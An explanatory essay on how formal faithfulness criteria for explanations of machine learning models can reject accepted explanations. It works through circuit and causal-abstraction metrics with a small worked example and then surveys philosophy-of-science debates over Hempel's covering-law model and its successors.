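# When a formal criterion for faithful explanation rejects explanations everyone accepts

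## What the criteria say and how one can be wrong

A faithfulness criterion is a formal test of whether an explanation matches what a system really does. Machine learning researchers apply such tests to explanations of trained models. An explanation may be a highlighted phrase, given as the reason a program classified a film review as negative, or a diagram of the few parts of a neural network that carry out some task. Philosophers of science have long proposed comparable conditions for scientific explanations. The tests are meant to catch explanations that sound right but are wrong. But sometimes a test rejects an explanation that everyone accepts, so either the test or the shared judgment must be revised.

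In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested for this conflict. They simulated ten systems whose explanations specialists accept, including a gas of interacting particles explained by the gas laws and a transistor circuit explained by a network of logic gates. They then made faulty versions of each case by altering the system, the explanation or the translation between them, and scored the sound and faulty versions with more than thirty measures of explanatory validity. Several measures gave a high error to the sound explanations. One of these compares Sobol indices, which divide the variation in an output among the inputs, and it is sensitive to details of the input distribution that don't affect the causal relationships. Méloux and colleagues dropped this measure, since its high error was no reason to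 doubt that logic gates explain circuits.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the system does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Neither guarantees the other, but researchers often confuse the two, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider dangerous in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of how the program reached it. The worst case may be that the judge relies on an explanation that is convincing but false.

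They also imagine a system that colours the words supposedly behind each of its outputs. It colours random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users find coloured words more convincing than coloured punctuation, so they trust the correct outputs more and do better at their task, even though the colouring has nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs.

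Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This seems to be a problem for checking a criterion against accepted explanations, because acceptance is also a human judgment. How serious the problem is depends on what the acceptance is based on.

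### What makes an explanation accepted

The best ground for accepting an explanation is that someone built the system to work that way, because then nobody has to guess at its method. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set the weights of a small neural network by hand to judge two pairs of shapes. The network compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results, and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does.

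However, a model's design supports only those claims about its reasoning that the design guarantees. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of language tasks with evidence marked by people, treats "hard selection" models as faithful by construction. In such a model, one module selects a snippet of text and another gives the verdict after seeing only that snippet. This guarantees that the verdict came from the snippet, but doesn't show which words in the snippet mattered or why the first module chose them. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and want every claim of built-in interpretability tested like any other, because researchers once made that claim for attention weights (the numbers that set how much each word counts in a network) and later work cast doubt on it.

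Explanations from settled science, such as the gas laws, are supported by experiment and derivation, since nobody designed gases to obey them. Such an explanation holds at one level of description and within limits. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for dense gases, so a criterion that rejects it there is correct. Méloux and colleagues apply sound explanations outside their proper range as one way of making them wrong.

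Shared intuition is the weakest ground, and it covers two situations. When the system is opaque, agreement among people is only evidence of plausibility. The ERASER annotators agreed well about which words in a text support its label, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.62 and 0.85 across six datasets. But they were judging the text, and none of them had looked inside a model. In a philosopher's thought experiment, the author stipulates every cause, so the only open question is what should count as the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection does not apply there. A defender of the criterion can still reply that the intuition is mistaken, but that is hard to defend when somebody set the network's weights by hand.

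### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when a criterion classifies an accepted explanation as unfaithful, and a false acceptance occurs when it classifies a known wrong explanation as faithful. One false rejection refutes the claim that the criterion is necessary, meaning that every faithful explanation passes it. One false acceptance refutes the claim that it is sufficient, meaning that every explanation that passes is faithful. A criterion can be necessary without being sufficient. For example, a test that passes everything never produces a false rejection, but it is useless because it can't distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

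Refutations of this sort can be too easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that an explanation approximates the system's reasoning and so loses information, which means it will fail to match the system on some inputs. They prefer grades of faithfulness, so that a method could be faithful enough for one task or one region of inputs and not for another. Grades prevent some false rejections, because they allow a criterion to tolerate small errors in an accepted explanation. Tolerance doesn't help when an exact explanation still gets a poor grade, because the criterion is then measuring something other than exactness.

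Graded measures need cutoffs to separate valid explanations from invalid ones. Méloux and colleagues put their measures on a common scale of error and required valid explanations to score at most 0.10 and invalid ones at least 0.15. A valid explanation that scores 0.3 therefore counts as a false rejection, and an invalid one that scores 0.05 counts as a false acceptance.

A criterion can also reject a good explanation because it tests a claim that nobody made. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a highlighted phrase comes with no fixed claim attached. One reader may take it to mean that the verdict depended on the phrase, and another that the phrase was enough for the verdict. They regard faithfulness as an incompletely specified requirement and let the explanation's use determine which claim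 to test. On this view, many criteria measure something definite, but none is the only test of faithfulness.

### Two ways of intervening

Most of the criteria below involve changing part of a system and observing the output. Ablation replaces part of the system's input or internal activity with a neutral or resampled value, and the choice of value matters a good deal. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone (the right ending is "Mary"). Setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its average value, so they replaced the output with its mean over other sentences.

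Those other sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have left useful information in place, such as the repetition of one name, because every original sentence repeats a name.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the system on a "source" input, copies an internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value while the system processes a "base" input. If the explanation correctly describes what that value represents, it should predict the new output.

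### Criteria for features and for circuits

DeYoung and colleagues gave the standard pair of formulas for explanations that select part of an input. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its chosen class on input x, let r be the selected words, and let x∖r be the input without them.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

A good explanation has a *low* sufficiency score, because the selected words alone should keep the probability high, and a *high* comprehensiveness score, because removing them should lower it. A negative comprehensiveness score means that removing the words that supposedly explain the prediction raised its probability.

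On film reviews, these scores differed from human opinion. Word rankings from attention weights were closer to the annotators' (0.417 agreement) than those from LIME (0.280), a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered inputs. But LIME had better comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. We would expect this result if attention is more plausible but less faithful than LIME, provided that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

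A low comprehensiveness score may not always mean that an explanation is unfaithful. DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these scores to their hard-selection models, whose faithfulness they took as given. If someone did, and removed from a negative review the snippet that the model had used to reach its verdict, the model might select another negative sentence and reach the same verdict. Comprehensiveness would then be close to zero, even though the explanation is correct by construction.

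Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two scores can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier outputs 1 for an input with three features, P, Q and R. It outputs 0.5 for P alone, 0.3 for Q alone, 0.6 for P with R, and 0.9 for Q with R. P does better on sufficiency, because keeping only P lowers the output by 0.5, while keeping only Q lowers it by 0.7. Q, which does little alone but much more with other features, does better on comprehensiveness, because removing Q lowers the output by 0.4, while removing P lowers it by only 0.1.

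The usual explanation of a network's internals is a circuit, a subset of the components said to carry out a given behaviour. If M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is average task performance with everything outside C ablated, then C is sufficient when |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Wang and colleagues call this gap "faithfulness", which is narrower than the word's general meaning.

A circuit can pass that test and leave out half the mechanism, if the model contains a duplicate that does the same job. So Wang and colleagues added circuit completeness. For *every* subset K of C,

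|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

For every subset K of the circuit's components, the circuit without K should behave like the model without K. If the circuit omits a backup component that the model has, some choice of K will reveal the omission, because the model will keep working when the circuit stops. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) follow a common shortcut and test a single subset. They ablate the whole circuit and check that none of the behaviour remains.

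Minimality is the demand that the explanation contain no part that could be dropped. In its plain form, for every component v in C,

|F(C) − F(C∖{v})| should be large.

Wang and colleagues use a more lenient form. A component v earns its place if there is *some* subset K of the other components such that

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Under the lenient test, the component must make a difference after some other subset K is removed, even if it makes none while everything is present. When K is empty, this is the plain test, so whatever passes the plain test also passes the lenient one. The lenient test is meant to handle overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone.

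The word "completeness" has a second sense, unrelated to circuits. Attribution methods give every input feature an importance score, and attribution completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from a baseline input, such as a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents this as one of several axioms and offers a method that satisfies it, called integrated gradients. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the output's response to each feature along the way. Circuit completeness, by contrast, is about parts left out of an explanation. Arora and colleagues use the word in both senses in one paper.

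### Causal abstraction

A list of parts does not describe what the parts compute. Causal abstraction tests a fuller kind of explanation, a simple causal model H that should stand in for the detailed system L. H abstracts L when intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Mathematicians draw this as a diagram and say that it "commutes" when both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right end in the same place:

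```
intervention i on L  --- translate (ω) --->  intervention ω(i) on H
        |                                            |
    run L with i                              run H with ω(i)
        |                                            |
        v                                            v
  resulting state    --- translate (τ) --->    resulting state
       of L                                         of H
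```

Written as an equation, the criterion is τ(L under i) = H under ω(i) for every intervention i that has a translation ω(i). The function τ is the alignment map. In the version that Geiger and colleagues call constructive, each variable of H has its own group of low-level variables and a rule for computing its value from that group. The remaining low-level variables form a group that τ does not use.

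Commutation is all-or-nothing, and trained networks seldom satisfy it exactly. The usual graded substitute is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which L and H give the same output. IIA depends on which interventions the experimenter samples. Méloux and colleagues note that it also compares only outputs, so the intermediate variables can disagree even when the score is perfect. The interventions in the definition also leave the ignored group untouched, although an explanation that omits a component implies that the component does nothing. Méloux and colleagues therefore inject noise into the ignored components as well. Other related tests differ in the values they swap in; causal scrubbing, for example, draws them from any input that the explanation treats as equivalent.

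### A worked example

Suppose a system has three units, A, B and U, each of which copies one input and is either on (1) or off (0). The output Y is on exactly when A and B are both on, so U has no effect. All three units are currently on, so Y = 1, and the explanation is "A and B". Ablating a unit means setting it to 0, and F is the set of units that keep their values.

Keeping only A and B leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the ideal score. Removing them turns the output off, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 0 = 1, also ideal. Circuit completeness requires four comparisons, one for each subset K of the circuit:

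- K empty: F(A, B) = 1 and F(A, B, U) = 1.
- K = {A}: F(B) = 0 and F(B, U) = 0.
- K = {B}: F(A) = 0 and F(A, U) = 0.
- K = {A, B}: F(nothing) = 0 and F(U) = 0.

Every gap is zero. Dropping either A or B from the circuit changes the output from 1 to 0, so the explanation is minimal in the plain sense and therefore also in the lenient sense.

For attribution, we write the output as the product A × B so that it has a slope. Along the straight line from all inputs off to all inputs on, the slope with respect to A rises evenly from 0 to 1 and averages ½. Integrated gradients assigns ½ each to A and B and 0 to U, and these scores add up to 1, the change in output.

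For causal abstraction, let H read the same inputs as L and compute Y = A AND B, with U in the ignored group. If we replace A with its value from any source input, both L and H combine that value with B from the base input. They always agree on A, B and Y, so the diagram commutes and IIA is 100 per cent. Switching U off also changes nothing.

Comparing the right explanation with two wrong ones, "A alone" and "A, B and U", makes the example more informative. For causal abstraction, "A, B and U" means Y = A AND B AND U. For IIA, all eight inputs are equally likely as base and as source.

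| Criterion (ideal value) | "A and B" | "A alone" | "A, B and U" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit completeness, largest gap (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain minimality, lowest score of any part (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset-relative minimality, lowest score of any part (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution completeness, sum of scores (1) | ½ + ½ + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 1 |
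| IIA (100%) | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |

No criterion rejects the right explanation. Comprehensiveness and attribution completeness accept all three explanations, so neither is enough by itself to show that an explanation is right. Sufficiency and circuit completeness reject the explanation with a missing cause but accept the one with an idle cause. Minimality rejects both, though its reason for rejecting "A alone" is odd. A circuit containing only A never turns the output on, so removing A from it makes no difference. The IIA figure for "A alone" depends on the sample. It rises to 100 per cent if every base input has B on, and for those inputs the output does follow A alone.

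Even the correct explanation passes only under a sensible choice of ablation. Replacing A and B with their means over all eight inputs turns each into ½ and their product into ¼, so comprehensiveness drops from 1 to ¾. If the means are taken only over inputs in which A and B are both on, ablation replaces 1 with 1. The output doesn't change, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the correct explanation of the three-unit system fails the test.

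## Scientific explanations that philosophers' criteria turned away

Philosophers of science were arguing over false rejections long before there were trained networks to explain. They asked what makes an account of why something happened an explanation at all, which is a broader question than faithfulness, but their method was much the same. Someone proposed formal conditions, and critics looked for accepted explanations that failed them and bad explanations that passed. Most of the disputes start from the covering-law model, a criterion that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948.

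### The covering-law model

On this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises state particular facts and general laws, and whose conclusion describes what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, use the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which rises because it expands much more than glass does. Both movements follow from the laws of heat conduction and expansion, together with the facts about this thermometer.

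Hempel and Oppenheim require four things of such an argument:

1. The conclusion follows deductively from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. The premises are testable, at least in principle, by experiment or observation.
4. The premises are true.

The second condition excludes arguments that are valid but empty. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, his 1965 restatement, Hempel describes soap bubbles that creep out from under a hot glass and then shrink back. "The bubbles expanded and then receded" entails that they expanded, but it doesn't explain why. A law must also be more than a true generalisation. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, this doesn't explain why Harry Smith, a member, is bald, and it gives no reason to think a new member would be bald. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a law.

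The third condition adds little, because premises that entail an observable event are already testable. For the fourth, Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for the premises, but then an explanation could be correct for a time and stop being correct when new evidence arrived. They required the premises to be true instead, so that such an explanation would count as never having been correct.

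Since many laws give only probabilities, Hempel later added a statistical version. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of a history of these debates by one of their main participants, gives its form:

```
P(G | F) = r, where r is close to 1
b is F
=====================================  [r]
b is G
```

The double line means that the premises make the conclusion probable to degree r but do not guarantee it. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin.

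Adding a true premise can undermine an argument of this kind. For example, if Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain, his quick recovery was improbable. Hempel therefore required "maximal specificity". Roughly, if our knowledge puts Jones in a narrower class with a different chance of recovery, the explanation must use the chance for that class.

Both versions rest on Hempel's view that any acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must give us good reason to expect the event, either with certainty or with reasonably high probability. On this view, anyone who had known the premises of an adequate explanation before the event could have used them to predict it.

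### A spilled ink bottle and a rare disease

Michael Scriven, one of the model's main critics, gave an explanation that hardly anyone would doubt. While reaching for a dictionary, you bump the table with your knee and tip over an ink bottle, and the ink ruins the carpet. When someone asks how the carpet was damaged, you answer that you knocked over the ink. Your answer fails the first condition because, on its own, it doesn't entail that the carpet will have a stain, and it fails the second because it cites no law.

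Scriven added that a cave-man could have explained the spilled bottle by the knock to the table, and been just as certain as we are. Physics would not help to complete this explanation. The best available generalisation is that a bottle spills if you knock the table "hard enough", and the only way to tell whether a knock is hard enough is to see whether the bottle spills.

Salmon reports that Scriven thought a law could justify an explanation without being part of it. Suppose a car's radiator bursts after a night outside at 10°F without antifreeze. The cold and the missing antifreeze explain the damage. On Scriven's view, this explanation is already complete, but if someone doubts it, we can justify it with the law that water expands when it freezes.

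Scriven's other case is paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so the untreated infection seems to explain why a patient has paresis. But only about 25 per cent of people with latent untreated syphilis develop it, so someone who knew that a patient had untreated syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis. The explanation therefore fails the statistical version of the model. As Salmon points out, the case is not a counterexample to the deductive version, because the conclusion of a valid deduction is always certain given its premises.

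Hempel rejected the example, arguing that syphilis alone can't explain paresis because few people with syphilis develop it. Otherwise we could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by saying he had bought a ticket, since only ticket-holders can win.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* summarises Bas van Fraassen's view that a why-question always asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative. In Hempel's lottery comparison, buying a ticket helps to explain why this man won rather than his neighbour who never bought one, but not why he won rather than another ticket-holder. Similarly, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis rather than someone who was never infected, but not why this patient has it rather than another patient with untreated syphilis. Hempel's reply is therefore convincing only when the comparison is with other untreated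 patients.

Denying the case is also harder to defend when similar cases come from settled medicine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who smokes two packs of cigarettes a day for 40 years. That person is still unlikely to get lung cancer, so a strict high-probability condition rules out smoking as the explanation if they do.

### Can a hidden law save the model?

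For the ink bottle, Hempel instead argued that the explanation contains more than it states. Saying that the carpet was stained *because* you knocked the table implies more than that one event followed the other. It also implies that, in such circumstances, knocking a table generally leads to a stained carpet. This general claim is the missing law, even if the speaker couldn't formulate it.

Hempel compared the speaker to a carpenter who can judge the area of a circle accurately without knowing the mathematical definition of area. The carpenter's skill doesn't show that the definition is irrelevant. The cave-man is also more likely to be wrong than Scriven thought. If he assumes that every opaque liquid stains every cloth, he is wrong about mercury and about ink on specially treated fabric.

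Whether a suitable law exists depends on exactly what we want to explain. Elementary fluid mechanics may be enough to explain why ink leaked out of a full, open bottle that tipped over. No known law explains the stain's particular size and shape, but someone who says "I knocked over the ink" doesn't claim to explain those. Hempel placed the ordinary explanation between these extremes and expected scientists to find increasingly detailed laws to support it.

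An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* finds several weaknesses in this "hidden structure" reply. One is that too many structures could be hidden. There may be a rough law about knees and tables beneath the ink explanation, as well as derivations from classical mechanics and quantum physics. It is unclear in what sense a remark about a knee contains any of these, let alone all of them.

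Peter Railton imagined an "ideal text" containing every causal and lawful fact that bears on an event. He proposed that an ordinary statement explains the event if it reduces our uncertainty about what the ideal text contains. This criterion accepts far too much. As Railton recognised, the statement that the ideal text for a radioactive decay has more than a hundred English words would count as an explanation of the decay. A bare correlation would also count, because it suggests that one thing causes the other or that they share a cause.

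The hidden law also seems to play no part in anyone's understanding. Hempel thought that explanations help us by showing that we should have expected the event, given the laws. But most people who accept the ink explanation have never thought of a relevant law, and some have no concept of a law of nature, so their understanding can hardly come from a derivation they don't know about. A full physical derivation might not be a good ideal either, since in economics it would be impossibly long and full of irrelevant detail.

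These objections don't refute Hempel's observation that causal claims have some generality. If a doctor says that a treatment caused an improvement, we look for similar results in similar patients. But the objections do show that a defender must do more than assert that a law exists, since anyone with a bad explanation can assert the same. Hempel and Oppenheim had seen part of this problem in 1948. They accepted "the sugar disappeared because I put it in hot tea" as an abbreviated explanation that we could complete, but doubted that we could complete one that attributed an artist's work to the artist's neurosis.

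### Bad explanations that pass

The covering-law model also accepts explanations that almost everyone rejects. Suppose a flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the length *s* of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

This derivation explains the shadow. But we can rearrange the equation to h = s × tan θ and derive the height of the pole from the shadow. The premises are still true and still include the law about light, so under the model the shadow explains the pole's height, even though explanation apparently works only in the other direction.

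Irrelevant premises cause a different problem. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) describes John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the argument meets every condition, even though Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. Henry Kyburg's example is a sample of table salt that dissolves in water after someone casts a "dissolving spell" on it. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, because all salt does.

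A defender could say that the four conditions were meant only as necessary, so these examples don't refute them. Salmon replied that the 1948 paper went on to offer a full definition, with conditions that were supposed to be both necessary and sufficient. Even without that definition, a large group of bad explanations with the same fault would show that some condition was missing.

### Replacing high probability with relevance

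Salmon thought that the pills and the spell revealed the wrong starting point. We already had good reason to expect that Jones would not become pregnant, and the pills did nothing to change the probability. So an explanation should cite what makes a difference to the probability, whether or not the result is high. Within a group A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

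As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the model, an explanation of why some member of A has B consists of three pieces of information:

- the probability of B in the whole group A;
- a division of A into cells with different probabilities of B, such that no further factor changes the probability within any cell (a "homogeneous" division);
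- the cell to which the individual belongs.

To apply this to paresis, suppose that 2 per cent of a population have latent untreated syphilis, that a quarter of them develop paresis, and that nothing else affects the probability of developing it. The probability of paresis is then 0.25 among people with untreated syphilis, 0 among everyone else, and 0.005 in the whole population. These figures, plus the fact that the patient had untreated syphilis, explain the patient's paresis, even though 0.25 is low.

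The pills correctly don't count as an explanation under the model, since a man's probability of pregnancy is 0 with or without them. The model also handles the standard barometer case. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, since low atmospheric pressure causes both. Once we know the pressure, the reading no longer changes the probability of a storm, so it counts as irrelevant under the model.

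| Proposed explanation | Usual judgment | Covering-law model | Statistical-relevance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee explains ink stain | Good | Rejects as stated | Rejects as stated |
| Untreated syphilis explains paresis | Good | Rejects | Accepts if nothing else matters |
| Shadow explains height of flagpole | Bad | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pills explain why a man isn't pregnant | Bad | Accepts | Rejects |
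| Spell explains why salt dissolves | Bad | Accepts | Rejects |
| Barometer reading explains storm | Bad | Accepts, given a strict law | Rejects |

The repair had several drawbacks. If untreated syphilis explains why one patient develops paresis, the same information explains why another untreated patient doesn't. Salmon accepted this result, though he knew many people would find it strange. An explanation can even cite something that made the outcome less likely. Suppose half of all patients recover quickly from an infection, but only a tenth of those with an untreated resistant strain do. If a patient in the second group recovers quickly, the model lets us explain the recovery by citing membership in that group.

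The requirement of a homogeneous division also excludes many explanations. Recovery from an infection depends on the patient's immune system, general health and the exact strain, so a division by treatment and resistance is almost never homogeneous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, it is doubtful that any example outside quantum mechanics meets the requirement. If some unknown difference separates the quarter of untreated syphilis patients who get paresis from the rest, the strict model excludes even the explanation of paresis by syphilis, which it was supposed to rescue.

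The most serious cost is that statistical relevance has no direction. If we multiply both sides of the definition by P(C | A), assuming that this is not zero, we get

P(B and C | A) ≠ P(B | A) × P(C | A)

Statistical relevance is symmetric, so a flagpole's shadow is as relevant to the flagpole as the flagpole is to the shadow. Adding more variables doesn't always show which is the cause and which is the effect. When pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm, the pattern of relevance is the same as it would be if the reading caused the pressure and the pressure caused the storm.

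### Causes and mechanisms

Salmon concluded that statistics alone could not identify causes, and by 1984 had built a new model based on physical processes. In this model, a causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but if you distort a moving shadow at one point, the distortion disappears unless you keep producing it. Explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the interactions in which they changed one another.

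This seems to account for why the flagpole explains its shadow and not the reverse, because light passes the pole on its way to the ground and nothing travels from the shadow to the pole. But the model's standard cases are collisions and other contact between objects. Newton's explanation of the planets' orbits cites a force that acts across empty space, with no process to trace, so a strict version of the model rejects one of the most famous explanations in science.

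Relevance is again a problem. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that a chalked billiard cue transmits both momentum and blue chalk to the ball. Both are part of the causal history, but only the momentum explains why the ball went into the pocket. To exclude the chalk, we need to ask what would have happened without it, and such tests have trouble with redundant causes.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver later applied the causal approach to scientific models. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they propose a "model-to-mechanism mapping" requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model may omit details and contain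 some idealisation, but some of it must correspond to the mechanism.

The argument for the requirement resembles the barometer case, in that an equation can predict a phenomenon accurately without giving its cause. One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is a model of people wagging their two index fingers. As the fingers speed up, they suddenly switch from moving in opposite phases to moving in step, and a simple equation captures the change. Kaplan and Craver regard the equation as a good description but not an explanation, because its variables describe the movement and not the parts of the nervous system that produce it.

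Their opponents hold that accurate predictions and fine-grained descriptions can be enough to make a model explanatory, according to *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025), a review of accounts of explanation and their use on AI systems. Schuster and Boge think different kinds of explanation suit different purposes. For instance, researchers sometimes use a neural network to compress data and then look for a compact equation that fits. The equation may capture the causal structure of the physical system that produced the data without being faithful to how the network computes.

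#### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

The hardest test of the mapping requirement is probably the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in 1952 described the electrical impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre. Their main equation adds up the currents across the fibre's membrane:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

Here V is the voltage, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium and by a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance (how easily current can flow), and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each current stops. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and determine what fraction of the maximum potassium and sodium conductance is in use. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from the equations that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2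 metres per second.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers of n and m, and the rates at which n, m and h change, to fit their measurements. Nobody in 1952 could say which parts of the membrane these quantities described, and Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was not evidence for a particular mechanism. Craver therefore argued that the equations did not explain how the membrane changes its conductance. That explanation came with the later discovery of ion channels, the proteins that let sodium and potassium through.

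Critics thought this demoted one of neuroscience's great achievements. Arnon Levy argued in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014) that Hodgkin and Huxley left molecular detail out of their model on purpose. The model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of a very large number of small events, and this explanation doesn't require knowing what the events are made of.

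Some of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the equations are supposed to explain. The voltage, the capacitance and the separate sodium and potassium currents correspond to real features of the membrane. Given how the conductances change, these features explain why the voltage rises and falls. The equations don't explain why the conductances change. The mapping requirement can accept the equations as an explanation of the voltage and reject them as an explanation of the conductances, and then it isn't clear that it rejects any accepted explanation.

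#### Efficient coding

Mazviita Chirimuuta presents a different challenge in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014). Many neurons appear to "normalise" their responses, each dividing its input by the combined activity of a group of neurons around it. Researchers find this pattern in mammalian vision and in the fruit fly's sense of smell, although the biological mechanisms differ. In the visual cortex, they first attributed it to a specific kind of inhibition, and they kept the normalisation model even when they found evidence against that mechanism.

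Part of the reason is that the model is also supported by an argument about efficiency. Neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to be similar, so neurons that respond to them carry overlapping information. Normalisation reduces the overlap, which lets the same number of neurons carry more information. Chirimuuta argues that this "efficient coding" account explains why neurons behave as they do. We can also use it to work out what would change if things were different, since another kind of visual environment would favour another code. But the account does not describe a mechanism, so the mapping requirement wrongly excludes it.

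A mechanist can reply that efficient coding may explain why brains have normalisation, but not how a given neuron carries it out. Even explaining why brains have it seems to require causes, because a code's usefulness can bring it about only if evolution favoured animals that used it or learning favoured connections that did. Showing that a code is efficient doesn't show that this happened. The reply is strongest against an explanation that shows only that a code is efficient. It is weaker if we ask why such different nervous systems share the same computation, because a list of their separate mechanisms would leave out what they have in common.

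### Explanations that seem to need no causes

#### The bridges of Königsberg

The city of Königsberg once had seven bridges connecting four areas of land. Nobody managed to take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and in 1736 Leonhard Euler showed why. Whenever walkers pass through an area, they enter by one bridge and leave by another. So every area must have an even number of bridges, except possibly the areas where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the others had three each, so all four had an odd number and the walk was impossible.

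Marc Lange, in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013), uses cases like this to argue that some explanations work without describing causes. Euler's proof shows that the walker had to fail. This necessity is stronger than that of any causal law, because no one could have completed the walk even if the laws of physics had been different.

A causal theorist can point out that the layout of the bridges is a physical fact, and that changing it changes the result. Removing any one bridge leaves only two odd areas, which can serve as the start and the end, so the walk becomes possible. On this view, the proof shows how the walker's success depends on something the city could alter. Lange answers that the question takes the layout for granted. We are asking why nobody could complete the walk over *these* bridges, so only the mathematics is left to explain it.

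Craver and Mark Povich made a more awkward objection in 2017, that Lange's account has a version of the flagpole problem. If someone crosses every bridge in a town exactly once, it follows mathematically that the town has at most two areas with an odd number of bridges. But the walk doesn't explain the layout. This inference is just as necessary as the one from the layout to which walks are possible, so Lange needs something besides mathematical necessity to explain why only the layout is explanatory. Facts about what depends on what are the obvious candidate, and these look a good deal like facts about causes.

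#### Minimal models

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a crude computer model of a fluid. Particles jump between the points of a hexagonal grid, and simple rules determine what happens when they collide. Real fluids don't work like this, but with enough particles, the model's average flow matches theirs. In a pipe, for example, the flow is fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

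If an explanation must represent the parts of the real system accurately, the grid model of fluid flow explains very little. Batterman and Rice think it explains the flow because we can show mathematically that most details don't matter. When we repeatedly average out small-scale detail, we find that a large class of systems, including the grid model and real fluids, behaves the same way at large scales.

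The causal theorist replies that in both the model and the fluid, particles interact only with nearby particles and collisions conserve momentum. These shared features may be the causes that matter, with everything else left out. Batterman and Rice respond that we also need to know why these features suffice. But an argument showing why they suffice might justify the explanation without being part of it, just as Scriven thought that the law about freezing water justified the explanation of the burst radiator. I see no general rule for separating an explanation from its justification.

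#### Idealised laws

The ideal gas law connects a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T:

PV = nRT

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Textbook accounts of explanation treat it as a standard example. On the view that most philosophers of science once shared, observed facts about gases are explained by this law, and the law by the theory of molecules, according to Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*. But the law is not exactly true of any real gas, because molecules take up space and attract one another. Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition, which requires true premises, therefore rejects an explanation that supporters of their model accepted.

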